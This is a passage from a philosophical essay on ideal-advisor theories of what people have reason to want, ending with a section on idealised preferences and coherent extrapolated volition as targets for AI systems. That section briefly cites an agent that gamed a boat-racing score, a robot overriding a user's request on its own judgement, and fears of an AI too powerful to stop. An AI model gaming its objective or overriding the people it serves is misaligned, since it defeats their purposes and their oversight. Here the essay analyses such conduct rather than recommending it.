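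Bukoski's objection about authority, as Lindeman presents it, is that Smith uses "ideal" in two ways. In the argument from robustness, an ideal agent is one that is excellent *as an agent*, while in Smith's older theory of reasons it is a fully rational self whose desires are beyond rational criticism. Even if every excellent agent wants to help strangers, it does not follow that Vera's fully rational self does.

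Lindeman tries to connect the two. The fully rational self needs true beliefs because otherwise it would be right about what is desirable only by luck. For the same reason, she argues, it needs the desires that stop agents from undermining their own ability to deliberate. This argument is convincing for Vera's desire not to deceive herself. But a self that didn't care about the goatherd could still deliberate well, unless we also accept the more doubtful claim that it might come to depend on him. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith instead derives the authority of reasons directly from the standard for being an agent. He then has to explain why that standard should matter to anyone.

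### Why try to be a good agent?

Enoch made the best-known objection to constitutivism. Like his doubts about idealising, it concerns authority. He imagined a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever the theorist considers essential to agency. *Rationality, Shmationality* (Leffler, 2024) explains the objection by comparing agency to chess, which has rules and an aim but which nobody has to play. Similarly, we can ask why anyone should be an agent rather than a shmagent.

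Constitutivists often reply that nobody can give up agency as they can give up chess, because deciding to give it up would be an exercise of agency. Leffler answers that this does not cover beings who were never agents by the theorist's standard, since they have no agency to give up and its norms do not seem to apply to them. He is criticising theories that use agency to explain norms of rational consistency, but the objection applies to any theory that builds demanding principles into the definition of an agent.

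Smith's definition of an agent is easy to satisfy. A magpie meets it, and Daleks certainly do. A being that could neither know anything nor realise any desire would not be much like us, so it is hard to escape Smith's theory by being a shmagent. It is much easier to be an agent who doesn't care about being a good one. Similarly, a conscript may be unable to leave the army and still see no reason to be a good soldier.

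*Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, Enoch's critical examination of Smith's theory, takes up this difficulty. Lindeman quotes an earlier draft in which Enoch asks why we should care about the function of agency. She replies that Smith only has to show that it explains reasons everyone has, not that we must care about it. Enoch thinks this answers a substantial question with a fact about what the word "reason" means.

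Lindeman is right that the theory is not refuted just because someone is indifferent to it. A man can have a reason to see a doctor even if he doesn't care about his health, at least on theories that do not tie reasons to what he wants. But Smith wants to show that the Dalek is open to reasoned criticism, and his criticism is that it lacks desires that would make agents more secure in a world of ideal agents. The Dalek can agree, and reply that it has never lived in such a world or wanted to be that sort of agent. Smith can still call it a bad agent, but it may care no more about that than about Lenman's "He is malignant!"

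## Other ways of giving other people a place in the advice

Michael Smith makes the ideal self care about other people. Other philosophers leave the ideal self unchanged and take other people into account afterwards, or take the advice from someone other than the ideal self.

These approaches can disagree even about a simple lie. Suppose Nadia and Felix are the only serious candidates for a job restoring paintings at a museum. Felix has lost the advertisement and asks Nadia when applications close. If she tells him the truth, which is Friday, he will apply and get the job. If she says the following Monday, he will miss the deadline, she will get the job, and nobody will ever find out that she lied.

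Nadia-Plus, the A-plus that Railton would consult, knows how much Nadia would enjoy the job, how she would feel about the lie in five years' time and how Felix would take his disappointment. If knowing all this would make Nadia care about Felix, or if the lie would spoil the job for her, Nadia-Plus would want her to tell the truth. But suppose that Nadia has no intrinsic desire to be honest, that vividly picturing Felix's disappointment would not move her, and that she would enjoy the job for thirty years. Nadia-Plus would then want her to lie, and on Railton's account the lie would be good for her.

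On Michael Smith's theory, telling Felix "Monday" would interfere with his efforts to know the world, so Nadia has a moral reason not to lie, alongside her non-moral reason to pursue the post. Ideal agents don't win posts by deceit, so telling the truth is presumably the option closest to how they live. If Felix had never asked, her silence would not interfere with him, and her only reason to mention Friday would be to help him.

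### Railton's social point of view

Railton can accept that the lie would be good for Nadia and still call it wrong. He thinks moral assessment mainly concerns cases where more than one person's interests are at stake, and that it does not automatically favour the strongest party or the person judging. He therefore explains moral rightness as rationality from a *social point of view*. To find out what is right, we ask what it would be rational to approve of if we had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. An act is more right the closer it comes to what we would then approve of.

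A-plus still has a role, because the interests we count are the objective interests that each person's A-plus would recognise. Railton also keeps his instrumental conception of rationality and changes only the end, from one person's good to everyone's.

To count interests equally, we need some way to compare them. Railton asks us to consider whether getting the post would matter more to us if we were Nadia or if we were Felix. He assumes that fully informed people would give fairly definite and stable answers, and he admits that this is a strong assumption. Rosati's doubts about understanding two characters at once apply here too. Railton replies that we already make a weaker comparison of this kind whenever we choose between actions that would leave us with different desires. He does not assume that these comparisons measure a single good such as happiness, so he denies that his theory is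 classical utilitarianism.

On this theory, the right act is still the one that produces the most good overall. Suppose the post is worth 12 to Felix and 10 to Nadia, and the museum would lose 3 by hiring her because Felix is the better restorer. Telling the truth then produces 12, while lying produces 7. But if Nadia were deeply in debt and the post were worth 18 to her, lying would produce 15, and she ought to lie.

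Railton could reply that we should assess the general practice. If applicants lied whenever they thought they needed a post more than their rivals did, nobody could trust anyone about deadlines, and desperate people would probably exaggerate their need. He applies his standard to norms and practices as well as acts, and counts the prohibition on breaking promises among the norms that have come closest to meeting it. But a single lie that nobody discovers does the practice no harm. Smith's theory gives Nadia a more reliable reason to be honest, because it does not depend on how much she and Felix stand to gain.

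Railton also wants rightness to help explain what happens in the world, as he thinks a person's interests do. He compares this to explaining a roof's collapse under snow by saying that the rafters ought to have been thicker. The "ought" is informative because everyone wants roofs to stay up. Similarly, he argues, a society that discounts a group's interests creates a potential for unrest. The group may lose morale and respect for authority while everyone still believes the society is just, so people's beliefs about justice cannot explain the trouble. If the group manages to organise, it puts pressure on the society to take its interests into account.

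Railton thinks this pressure helps explain why people have gradually extended moral concern from the tribe to the whole species. It also helps explain why prohibitions on theft and aggression developed more readily than those on slavery. Almost anyone can rob or attack almost anyone else, so everyone gains from restraint, whereas masters have much less to fear from slaves. Railton doesn't claim that history moves steadily in the right direction, and he points out that plantation slavery in the Americas emerged late and lasted for centuries.

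The mechanism he describes depends on power as well as on interests. Young children and future generations cannot organise, so he has to assume that other people come to treat those groups' interests as their own. Unrest may therefore be a sign that a society is ignoring someone's interests, but calm is much weaker evidence that everyone's interests are being considered.

### Railton's answer to the free rider

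Nadia resembles David Hume's "sensible knave", who benefits from other people's honesty and cheats whenever it suits him. The knave understands justice perfectly well, and his schemes depend on knowing who is just and who only seems to be. Railton imagines him admitting that his attitude is unjust and adding, "But what is that to me?"

Railton accepts that the knave may have no reason to be just, but denies that this exempts the knave from moral requirements. He compares these requirements with those of logic. A man might have two contradictory beliefs about people he met long ago, buried among thousands of trivial memories. He may have no reason to look for the contradiction, since the search would take enormous effort and do him no good. By the standards of logic, he still ought not to believe both things. Similarly, Nadia morally ought to tell Felix the truth, because honesty is rational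 from a point of view that includes her interests along with everyone else's. If people had moral duties only when they had reasons to fulfil them, they could escape those duties by having knavish desires.

This answers a knave who claims that morality does not apply to her, but not one who asks why she should care. Railton does not think that argument alone can make her care. He points out that many people want to justify themselves impartially, and that some have even died for religions and ideologies because these were said to represent a universal standpoint. For the rest, he would rather change their circumstances than try to prove them irrational. He thinks we should ask how to arrange social life so that acting morally is more often rational, given people's ends. If the museum emailed the deadline to everyone who enquired, lying would gain Nadia nothing, and Nadia-Plus would have no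 reason to want her to lie.

Michael Smith would find this unsatisfactory because he wants even the knave to have moral reasons. Railton doubts that morality would seem any more important to us if someone proved that it served even the most repugnant ends.

### Agreement among ideal people

*Contractualists* think that morality, or part of it, depends on what people would agree to under special conditions, whereas Railton's social point of view does not involve people discussing anything with one another. Southwood's *Contractualism for Us as We Are* uses the example of a version in which the parties are counterparts of all of us who deliberate together perfectly. They are sincere and clear, try to persuade one another, are open to persuasion, and examine their own attitudes. Their task is to agree on a common code to live by, and an act is wrong if the code forbids it. People this committed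 to sincerity would surely forbid Nadia's lie.

But a code that suits perfect deliberators may not suit us. They would probably settle their disputes by long discussions that included everyone. Actual people often lack the time for this, and if they tried, the loudest person might win. This is another case of the conditional fallacy. Jussi Suikkanen worries that perfect deliberators, who never bribe or threaten one another, would see no need for a rule against it. Southwood replies that such a rule could stop the temptation from arising, and that people also use rules to express what they value. For that reason, a society in which nobody would ever torture anyone might still want to ban torture.

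Southwood wants the code to suit us, so he borrows Michael Smith's advice model and has the ideal parties agree on how *actual people* are to live. He then raises an objection to his own proposal. An ideal self can want an actual person to do something, but an agreement is a collective decision, and people can decide only what they themselves will do. Nadia can want Felix to take up the cello, but she cannot make that decision for him. It therefore seems incoherent to say that ideal people agree that *we* will live by a code. The parties also cannot claim to represent us, because we never authorised them.

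Southwood's solution relies on conditional decisions. On Thursday, someone can decide to take ibuprofen if they drink too much on Saturday. The ideal parties decide only for themselves, but in the same way they can decide to live by a certain code if they have our characteristics and are in our circumstances.

Making the parties consider our circumstances creates the opposite danger, which Southwood calls the *concessional fallacy*. A theory commits this fallacy if it gives wrong answers because it concedes too much to how people actually are. Suppose affluent people ought to give 10 per cent of their income to people in dire need, and almost none of them do. (Southwood leaves the percentage open.) The parties know this, and it seems impossible, irrational or at least pointless to decide to do something you know you won't do. They might therefore agree on 2 per cent, and the theory would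 wrongly imply that 2 per cent is enough. A single ideal self does not face this problem, because it can want a miser to give 10 per cent while knowing that he won't.

Southwood replies that even if we don't give 10 per cent, we might do so *if we had agreed to*. We would fail to do some things even after agreeing to, such as bowling a cricket ball at 160 kilometres an hour, but we have no duty to do them because we are unable to. We fail to do other things only because we never decide to do them, and agreeing would include deciding. Southwood also considers weakness of will. He finds the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet so dull that he would probably give up on the complete works even if he resolved to read them. But he might persevere if he had made the decision with other people and had taken to heart a principle that required it.

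This reply only partly succeeds. People can be able to do something, sincerely agree to do it and still mostly fail. Southwood's parties also choose a code for people who have accepted it, and most of us haven't. A rule that everyone should remind their rivals of deadlines might work very well if everyone followed it, but if Nadia were the only one who did, she might keep losing posts to people who kept quiet.

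Southwood allows for people who break the rules. The parties can agree that we must not shout at our spouses, and that if we do, we must apologise and be especially kind afterwards. Someone who gives 2 per cent still does wrong, but does better than someone who gives nothing. If Nadia has already lied to Felix, the code can require her to ring him before Friday.

### Advisors outside the person

We could also replace the ideal self with somebody who cares about the person. Darwall (2002) argues in *Welfare and Rational Care* that a person's good is what one should want for her insofar as one cares for her. The one who cares can be anybody, including the person herself.

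Darwall argues that a person's good must differ from what she values, because people often value things that will not benefit them. For example, some of what he tries to provide for his children will help them only decades after his death, if ever. If realising one's values were the same as benefiting, nobody could sacrifice their own good for something they valued more.

People can also fail to value their own good. A depressed man may prefer to stay in bed while admitting that going out with friends would be better for him. He doesn't see why that matters, because he doesn't think he is worth caring about. To empathise with him is to imagine how worthless he feels, whereas to sympathise is to see him as someone who matters and want him to have the evening out. If he would still feel contempt for himself when fully informed, his ideal self, A-plus, might also want him to stay in bed.

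Darwall's definition would be circular if caring for someone just meant wanting what is good for them. He replies that caring is a real psychological state that we can recognise without defining it. We can explain why a woman wants her friend to do well by saying that she cares about him, but never the reverse. His reply also offers an answer to Shemmer's worry that we cannot make an advisor benevolent without already relying on the idea of well-being.

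Unlike Railton, Darwall does not try to define a person's good in purely factual terms. He imagines a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold only 12. Two people who care about him could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the illusion is good for him. Darwall thinks they disagree about what they *should* want for his sake, and he keeps that "should" in his definition.

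Suppose Nadia has an aunt who cares about her. Darwall thinks that people benefit greatly from activities in which they realise and appreciate important values, and restoring paintings is a good example. Insofar as the aunt cares only about Nadia, she should want Nadia to get the post, and Felix's disappointment gives her no reason to object to the lie. She may still object if Nadia would have to be guarded with her colleagues for thirty years. So the aunt will often agree with Nadia-Plus. If she also cares about Felix, she will want each of them to have the post, and she can't work out what to do from her care for them alone when only one can have it.

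Adam Smith's impartial spectator is better placed to choose between them. On Ben-Moshe's account, we first learn to see ourselves through the eyes of the people around us. We want to deserve their approval as well as to have it, and we discover that they are often ignorant or biased. So we imagine a spectator who is well informed and has no stake in the matter. From this point of view, Nadia is "but one of the multitude", and her interests count no more than Felix's.

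On Ben-Moshe's account, the spectator considers Nadia's interests as they appear in her life and Felix's as they appear in his, rather than merging everyone's desires into one system and maximising their satisfaction. The spectator can therefore condemn the lie even if Nadia needs the post more, but has no method for weighing their interests in harder cases.

Ordinary people can construct this spectator from their own experience, unlike Firth's godlike observer. But a spectator constructed within one society may share its prejudices. Adam Smith accepted some variation, and observed that manners Russians would admire as polite might seem barbaric at the French court. To rule out slavery and genocide, Ben-Moshe distinguishes a *societal* spectator, who may still have the society's biases, from a *universal* one, who could be any person and considers everyone the action affects.

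It is not clear how people get from the first to the second. A slaveholder could imagine a perfectly neutral judge of disputes between slaveholders. To include the slaves, he would have to recognise that their interests count, which he fails to do. Ben-Moshe can call the slaveholder's restriction arbitrary, but that judgement already assumes that people matter equally.

### Thinking a problem through together

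An ideal self or an imagined spectator reaches a verdict without discussing it with the person concerned. Real advisors rarely work like that. In *Thinking Together*, Habgood-Coote (2024) treats advising as a way of pooling people's ability to deliberate, and rejects the "deference model", on which an ignorant person seeks out a wise one and accepts their judgement. On his view, the advisor and the person asking for help treat the problem as if they shared it, but the problem and the decision still belong to the person asking. The advisor need not know more than that person.

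In one of Habgood-Coote's examples, Hannah designs a marathon training plan for Tariq, which he decides to follow. She then starts phoning him early to get him out of bed, delivering his meals and booking his physiotherapy. This may be useful, but she is no longer just advising him. Sneddon (2023), in *A theory of advice*, also gives the other person's thinking a central place. He defines advising someone to do something as intentionally presenting it to them as worth reasoning to, roughly as a conclusion worth reaching by thinking it through.

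None of this refutes Railton or Michael Smith, because the ideal selves in their accounts only have to want things for people, not talk to them. Southwood calls the name "advice model" misleading for this reason.

Habgood-Coote's account matters more if we want practical help. A friend might ask Nadia what she would say to Felix if they met at a conference next year. In answering, she might discover that she cares about honesty more than she thought. She would learn much less from being told what Nadia-Plus wanted. But the friend has to begin with Nadia's own beliefs and preferences, and Nadia makes the final decision, so if she is a determined knave, the two of them may only come up with a more convincing lie.

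### Starting from relationships

In her doctoral thesis, *Not by Reasons Alone*, Manne (2011) argues that philosophers rely too much on reasons when they explain morality. She agrees with Williams that people have a reason to do something only if it appeals to something they already care about. But she thinks that objective values provide the reasons, and that desires can only veto them.

It follows that a truly callous person may have no moral reason to stop hurting others. We therefore cannot explain what is wrong with such people by saying that they ignore their reasons. Manne thinks they mainly fail to recognise their social relationships to other people, including that of being fellow human beings.

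Many social concepts include rules about how to behave. For example, part of understanding friendship is knowing that friends help each other. If Felix is Nadia's friend, she may see at once that she can't lie to him, even if she believes she has no reason to tell the truth. Manne thinks it is odd even to ask whether the fact that the drowning woman is your wife gives you a special reason to save her, because part of being married is that you don't let your wife drown in order to save a stranger.

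Manne and Railton both deny that a knave must be irrational, but they criticise him differently. Railton says the knave ought to behave better even if he has no reason to. Manne says we can call him wicked, but that he may be almost literally deaf to moral instructions.

Manne's approach fits how decent people usually think. Someone who refuses to betray a friend has rarely worked out what an ideal version of themselves would want. But relationships can have bad rules. Her own example, "You don't snitch on your friends", could protect a friend who was stealing from a charity. She acknowledges that slavery and enmity are social relationships too, and says that philosophers need to examine them carefully. If Nadia and Felix are only rivals, the accepted rules of rivalry might permit the lie. To criticise such rules, we need a standard from outside the relationship, and both Railton's social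 point of view and the impartial spectator are attempts to provide one.

### The case for a self-directed advisor

Although there are many ways to include other people, one reason to keep an advisor that speaks only for one person's own improved desires is that people differ. Manne imagines an agony aunt who receives a letter from the painter Vincent van Gogh, aged thirty-five. He is poor and lonely, and he wants to know whether to go on painting or get a proper job. He says he cares only about painting, not comfort or fame. The agony aunt starts to list the pros and cons, but she is not sure whether to include his discomfort.

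Someone who cared about him would probably want him to be warm and well fed, whether or not he minded being cold and hungry. A self-directed advisor would first consider whether he would still be indifferent if he fully understood what years of poverty are like. If so, the advisor would count his discomfort only so far as it interfered with other things he cared about, such as painting. Manne's theory has a similar result, because his indifference would rule out comfort as a reason for him to stop. A painter with the same talent who longed for a family and a warm house might get the opposite advice.

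Darwall can reply that helping people to realise their values is almost always a significant part of promoting their good. But caring people easily confuse what they would want for themselves with what they should want for someone else. If we define a person's good by that person's own informed desires, we at least know whose desires determine it.

A self-directed advisor also lets us distinguish what is good for people from what is morally right. Suppose Nadia tells Felix the truth and loses the post. We can say that she did the right thing and lost something good by doing it. This explains why Felix should be grateful to her, and why it would be worth changing the application process so that honest people don't lose out. If we defined her good by the wishes of an advisor who cared equally about everyone, we might have to say that telling the truth was best for her, and then we couldn't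 describe what she lost. Michael Smith can still describe it, because he uses his ideal agent to explain reasons and separates moral reasons from non-moral ones. The problem arises only if we use a social advisor to define a person's *good*.

The distinction is less clear if Nadia already has moral concerns. If she values honesty for its own sake, Nadia-Plus may want her to tell the truth even though doing so will lose her the post. Honesty then seems to be good for her by Railton's definition, but Darwall would say this confuses what she values with what benefits her.

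This also affects Railton's account of what is right. Suppose the post would benefit Nadia slightly more than Felix, but Felix has a dozen devoted friends whose ideal selves all want him to get it. If we count each friend's wish as a separate interest, giving Felix the post may count as right just because he is popular. Railton could count only what each person's A-plus wants for that person's own sake, but to pick out those wishes he would need something like Darwall's idea of care.

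## Idealised values as a target for artificial agents

Designers of artificial agents have a more practical use for an ideal self than philosophers do. An agent that acts on someone's behalf needs a goal, and people often ask for things they would not want if they knew more. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a larger worry, shared by many researchers, that a self-improving AI could become too powerful to stop, and that the result could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours.

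### What an agent could follow

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI could follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were informed and rational, their objective interests, and moral values.

An AI that follows instructions literally may do what someone said but defeat their purpose. Gabriel mentions King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and an agent that researchers trained to score highly in a boat-racing game. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An AI that understood people's intentions would avoid these failures, but intentions can rest on mistakes, as when someone intends an AI to bring them a glass of bleach that they think is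 water.

An AI that follows revealed preferences infers people's goals from their behaviour and helps achieve them. This lets it act quickly without waiting for instructions, and economists have studied the approach for a long time. But the AI then inherits people's errors. Gabriel points out that people want things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction or extreme impatience. They also have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious, and those who have never had much come to want little. An AI that learned from people's choices would supply a smoker with cigarettes and would not offer books to a woman whose family never let her study.

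Informed preferences, as Gabriel defines them, are close to what Railton's A-plus would want, since they assume full information and skill in choosing means. They wouldn't reflect the smoker's ignorance of the risks. But they can still include harmful or unethical aims because, as Hume held, a fully informed person can have any aim. Gabriel therefore thinks an AI following them might still need limits on what it may do. Objective interests could supply some of these limits, but not all, since stealing can be in a person's interest without being permissible. He ends by favouring principles that people with very different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

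### Separating what people want from their mistakes

Nobody can observe informed preferences directly. An AI has to infer them from behaviour, and to do that it must know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe Boltzmann rationality, the model of choice that researchers most often use for such inferences:

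> P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, ∝ means "is proportional to", and EU(c) is how well the person can expect c to satisfy their preferences. The number β measures how reliably they choose the better option. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it rises they come closer to always choosing the best.

Suppose a man chooses milk over water 88 per cent of the time. The model fits him if milk is worth 1 to him, water is worth 0, and β is 2. It fits equally well if milk is worth −1 and β is −2, meaning that he dislikes milk and usually picks what he dislikes. Changing the sign of both numbers leaves their product unchanged, so the two descriptions predict the same choices, and observing him for longer won't distinguish them. We reject the second description because of what we already believe about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result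 by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out such descriptions.

An AI therefore needs assumptions about how people go wrong before it can correct their mistakes. These assumptions are easy to supply in the bleach example but much harder for someone who works eighty hours a week, because that person may love the work, fear poverty or never have considered stopping.

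### Learning what someone would want and deferring to them

Even an AI that could predict a person's ideal wishes would have to decide what to do about them. Suppose Ines, a tourist in the same state as Lonnie, asks her hotel's robot for a glass of milk. The robot's sensors suggest that she is dehydrated. It could act on her predicted ideal wish and bring clear liquids instead. It could tell her how milk is likely to affect her and then bring whatever she chooses. Or it could bring the milk without comment.

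*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) describes a case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this could advise him to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, or hand him B. The helper could also destroy A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into A, or let Fred make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. The helper can't work out which of these to do just from knowing that Fred would want the diamond.

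There are two tasks here. One is to learn what Ines would want on reflection, and the other is to defer to her while the answer is uncertain. A simple calculation shows how they are connected. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that Ines is dehydrated, and that each drink would do her the following good or harm:

| What the robot does | If she is dehydrated | If she is not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
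| Brings clear liquids | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Brings milk without comment | −5 | 6 | −3.9 |
| Informs her and does as she says | 10 | 6 | 9.6 |

Informing her is the best option because Ines may know something the sensors missed, such as how much water she drank an hour ago. But the bottom row is correct only if she always chooses well once she has the facts. If there were a one-in-five chance that she would insist on milk even when dehydrated, informing her would be worth only 6.9, and a robot that maximised expected value would bring clear liquids without asking. If the robot were certain that she was dehydrated, it would gain nothing by asking, even if she always chose well.

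Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer, but that reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident, and a confident robot may be wrong. Smith's reason not to interfere is more dependable. It holds however confident the robot is, because secretly replacing someone's drink interferes with her knowledge of what she is drinking. Ines's ideal self might supply another such reason. It has wishes about how the robot treats her as well as about what she drinks, so a robot that predicted only the best drink would miss some of them. For example, her ideal self may want the robot to tell her the truth even at the risk that she will choose milk.

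Yudkowsky advises human helpers to stop extrapolating a friend's wishes at the point where the friend would no longer readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him, because people are bad at predicting one another's considered wishes and too fond of meddling. But he thinks different precautions apply to a very powerful AI. If it warned Fred that his wish would kill him and then granted it because he insisted, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and shooting him. Informing someone and then obeying is a sensible rule for choices such as what to drink, where the person can survive a mistake.

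### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal for what such an AI should do is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. A person's *volition*, in his sense, is what they would want after certain improvements, as opposed to what they decide now. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B. The AI would extrapolate the volitions of all living people and act where they agreed. People would be extrapolated with four improvements:

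- **They know more.** Fred knows which box contains the diamond.
- **They think faster.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks has another week to think, and finds a simpler way.
- **They are more the people they wish they were.** Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others, but really he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If he would be horrified by his plan once his hatred faded, his volition does not include Steve's death.
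- **They "had grown up farther together".** The AI has to estimate how people would develop in one another's company, not what each would become alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky adds that the AI should extrapolate people's values only in ways they would want it to, and should count only the desires they would want counted.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky also names three things that can make an extrapolation unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as they are now. Yudkowsky calls these measures ad hoc and expects to replace them.

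Agreement, which Yudkowsky calls coherence, depends on how many people share a wish, how strongly they hold it and how muddled it is, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. He also thinks the AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand, this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. When spread and muddle are too great, a newly built AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

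CEV therefore includes a form of deferring as well as learning. But the AI defers to its programmers only when it detects that its extrapolation has become too chaotic, so it could fail to defer when a mistaken extrapolation looks orderly.

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on the online reference site Arbital, idealises people in three main ways: they know more facts, consider more arguments, and understand and control themselves better. On this account, the AI should act on wishes that nearly everyone would share after these changes, such as not being turned into paperclips, but should not intervene where people would still disagree, such as over pizza toppings. The account recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals, and advises against trying it on the first powerful AI built.

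One argument for CEV there is that people who disagree about values might still agree on a procedure, just as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can both accept that experiments should decide. But CEV also requires a decision about whose volitions to extrapolate, and the physicists face no similar choice. A commenter on the Arbital page points out that people could reasonably propose including only the living, everyone who has ever lived, or all creatures with volitions. Giving every living person equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so the people in a position to build or block the AI might not accept it.

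### How social CEV is

The clause about growing up together has each extrapolated person develop alongside others. Yudkowsky includes it partly for accuracy, since people do influence one another, and partly because he hopes it will capture the social forces that make people nicer. The other improvements start from Fred's own beliefs, his own wants and the sort of person he would like to be.

CEV is only partly social, because none of its clauses requires Fred to care about anyone. If he would still be selfish after learning more and growing up among others, his volition is selfish. His companions are ordinary people improving alongside him, whereas Smith's ideal agent lives among agents who already want to help and not to interfere. The rule about agreement then combines people's volitions without changing what any of them wants, like Railton's social point of view.

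Arbital considers what would happen if 90 per cent of extrapolated humanity were happy to own artificial people as slaves. The remaining 10 per cent might object strongly and still be unable to stop them, if the majority took enough pleasure in being masters. The proposed remedy is to check whether the project's contributors, once extrapolated, would accept or reject the result as a whole. If they would reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out whatever in people would disregard others if it had unchecked power. If the extrapolated contributors would reject the new result too, the AI shuts down.

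The argument for this filter is that people who think it acceptable to ignore others can hardly complain when others ignore them. That is a fair reply to the would-be slave owners, but the need for a filter shows that improving people's knowledge and reasoning was not enough. The designers themselves add the concern for others that Smith tried to derive from the nature of agency.

### A parliament of extrapolated selves

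An AI seems to need a way to extrapolate one person's volition before it can combine everyone's. Muehlhauser and Williamson (writing as crazy88), who came up with the glass of bleach example, call this extrapolation *personal CEV*. They test it against four of Sobel's objections, which concern disagreement among ideal selves, recovered memories, madness and contempt for ordinary life.

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a model that adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal of a parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. The AI simulates many versions of one person, starting from different times in their life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions join a parliament, where they vote on choices and trade with one another. Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that disagreement is then no longer a problem, because the parliament can settle it. The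 worries about memory and madness no longer apply, because no one has to live several lives and forget them. They accept that the members may still look down on ordinary life.

Trading improves on voting. Bridget's three ideal selves ranked nursing, farming and music so that each career lost to another by two votes to one, and no vote could settle the choice. Suppose they also have to decide where she lives and how she spends her evenings. The nurse cares most about the career, the farmer about living in the country, and the cellist about having time to practise. Each can give up its votes on two questions in return for getting its way on the third, and Bridget becomes a village nurse who plays in a quartet. All three may prefer this to leaving everything to chance. They would have nothing to trade if her career were the only question.

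The deal each member can get from a trade also depends on what happens if they fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version, as Arbital describes it, each member would then have an equal chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives enormous power to anyone who strongly wants others to suffer. Suppose that 1 per cent of the members would create a hell for everyone else, which each victim values at −100, while any other dictator would create a world worth 1 to each of them. An ordinary member's expected value is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01. Letting the cruel minority have everything in exchange for a promise not to create the hell is worth 0, so it is a better deal. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts this as more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

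Cederborg's example concerns different people, but the same thing could happen within one person's parliament. If one in a hundred of Bridget's extrapolated selves came to despise her and wanted her to be miserable, the other ninety-nine might have to make concessions to that self to prevent this. A different starting point for the bargaining would avoid the problem, but somebody has to choose it, and the choice affects what Bridget's volition turns out to be.

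### Whether finding values needs less than defining them

Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that personal CEV, unlike a definition of a person's good, only has to be reasonably accurate. They would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew what their parliaments had decided, even though no member would have experienced every possible life.

The parliament avoids some of what a definition requires, since it need not rank every pair of lives or make anything good by voting for it. But we still need something to compare its answers with to judge whether it is reasonably accurate. If it recommends clear liquids for Ines, we can see whether she feels better. If it recommends nursing for Bridget, her satisfaction ten years later is weak evidence that the advice was right, because farming might have taught her to enjoy that life just as much.

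Choosing the members raises another difficulty. If the AI simulates a hundred versions of Bridget and sixty of them learn about nursing first, the nurses have a majority. If it simulates equal numbers of nurses, farmers and cellists, the circularity returns. Muehlhauser and Williamson recognise that the model may need careful selection, since choosing members at random could fill the parliament with insane members if most possible lives drove a person insane. But to exclude them, the AI must be able to tell who is insane. A version of Bridget who gives away everything she owns might be deranged or admirable, and more data about her brain may not settle which.

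The AI also has to choose what to ask. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that even learning people's preferences requires a theory of value, because there are infinitely many comparisons one could ask them to make. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, one might ask about cases in which telling the truth would be unkind or keeping a promise would require a sacrifice. Someone who did not know what integrity was would not know to ask about these cases. Edelman and colleagues also argue that ideal preferences depend on a view about what counts as full information, which the preferences themselves cannot supply.

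Personal CEV therefore doesn't need a complete theory of value, but it does need enough of one to choose the members, set the agenda and recognise bad answers. How accurate it has to be depends on what the AI does with the result. Errors about drinks are easy to correct, but we may not be able to correct an error about what kind of superintelligence to create, which Muehlhauser and Williamson want personal CEV to help determine. Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should be slower to act than to prevent gives some protection, though an AI can also do lasting harm by preventing things.

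Simulations of Bridget also raise an ethical problem. If they are detailed enough to have experiences, the AI would be creating people in order to consult them, and would then have obligations to them. A cruder simulation would avoid this, but it might also predict her wishes less well.

### Norms for assistants

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to put CEV into practice, and propose a less ambitious target. They accept that informed preferences work well when people's preferences change only through learning. But preferences can also drift, adapt to oppressive conditions, or change because someone deliberately practises an art until they appreciate it. The later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones, so requiring preferences to be informed does not determine which ones an AI should serve.

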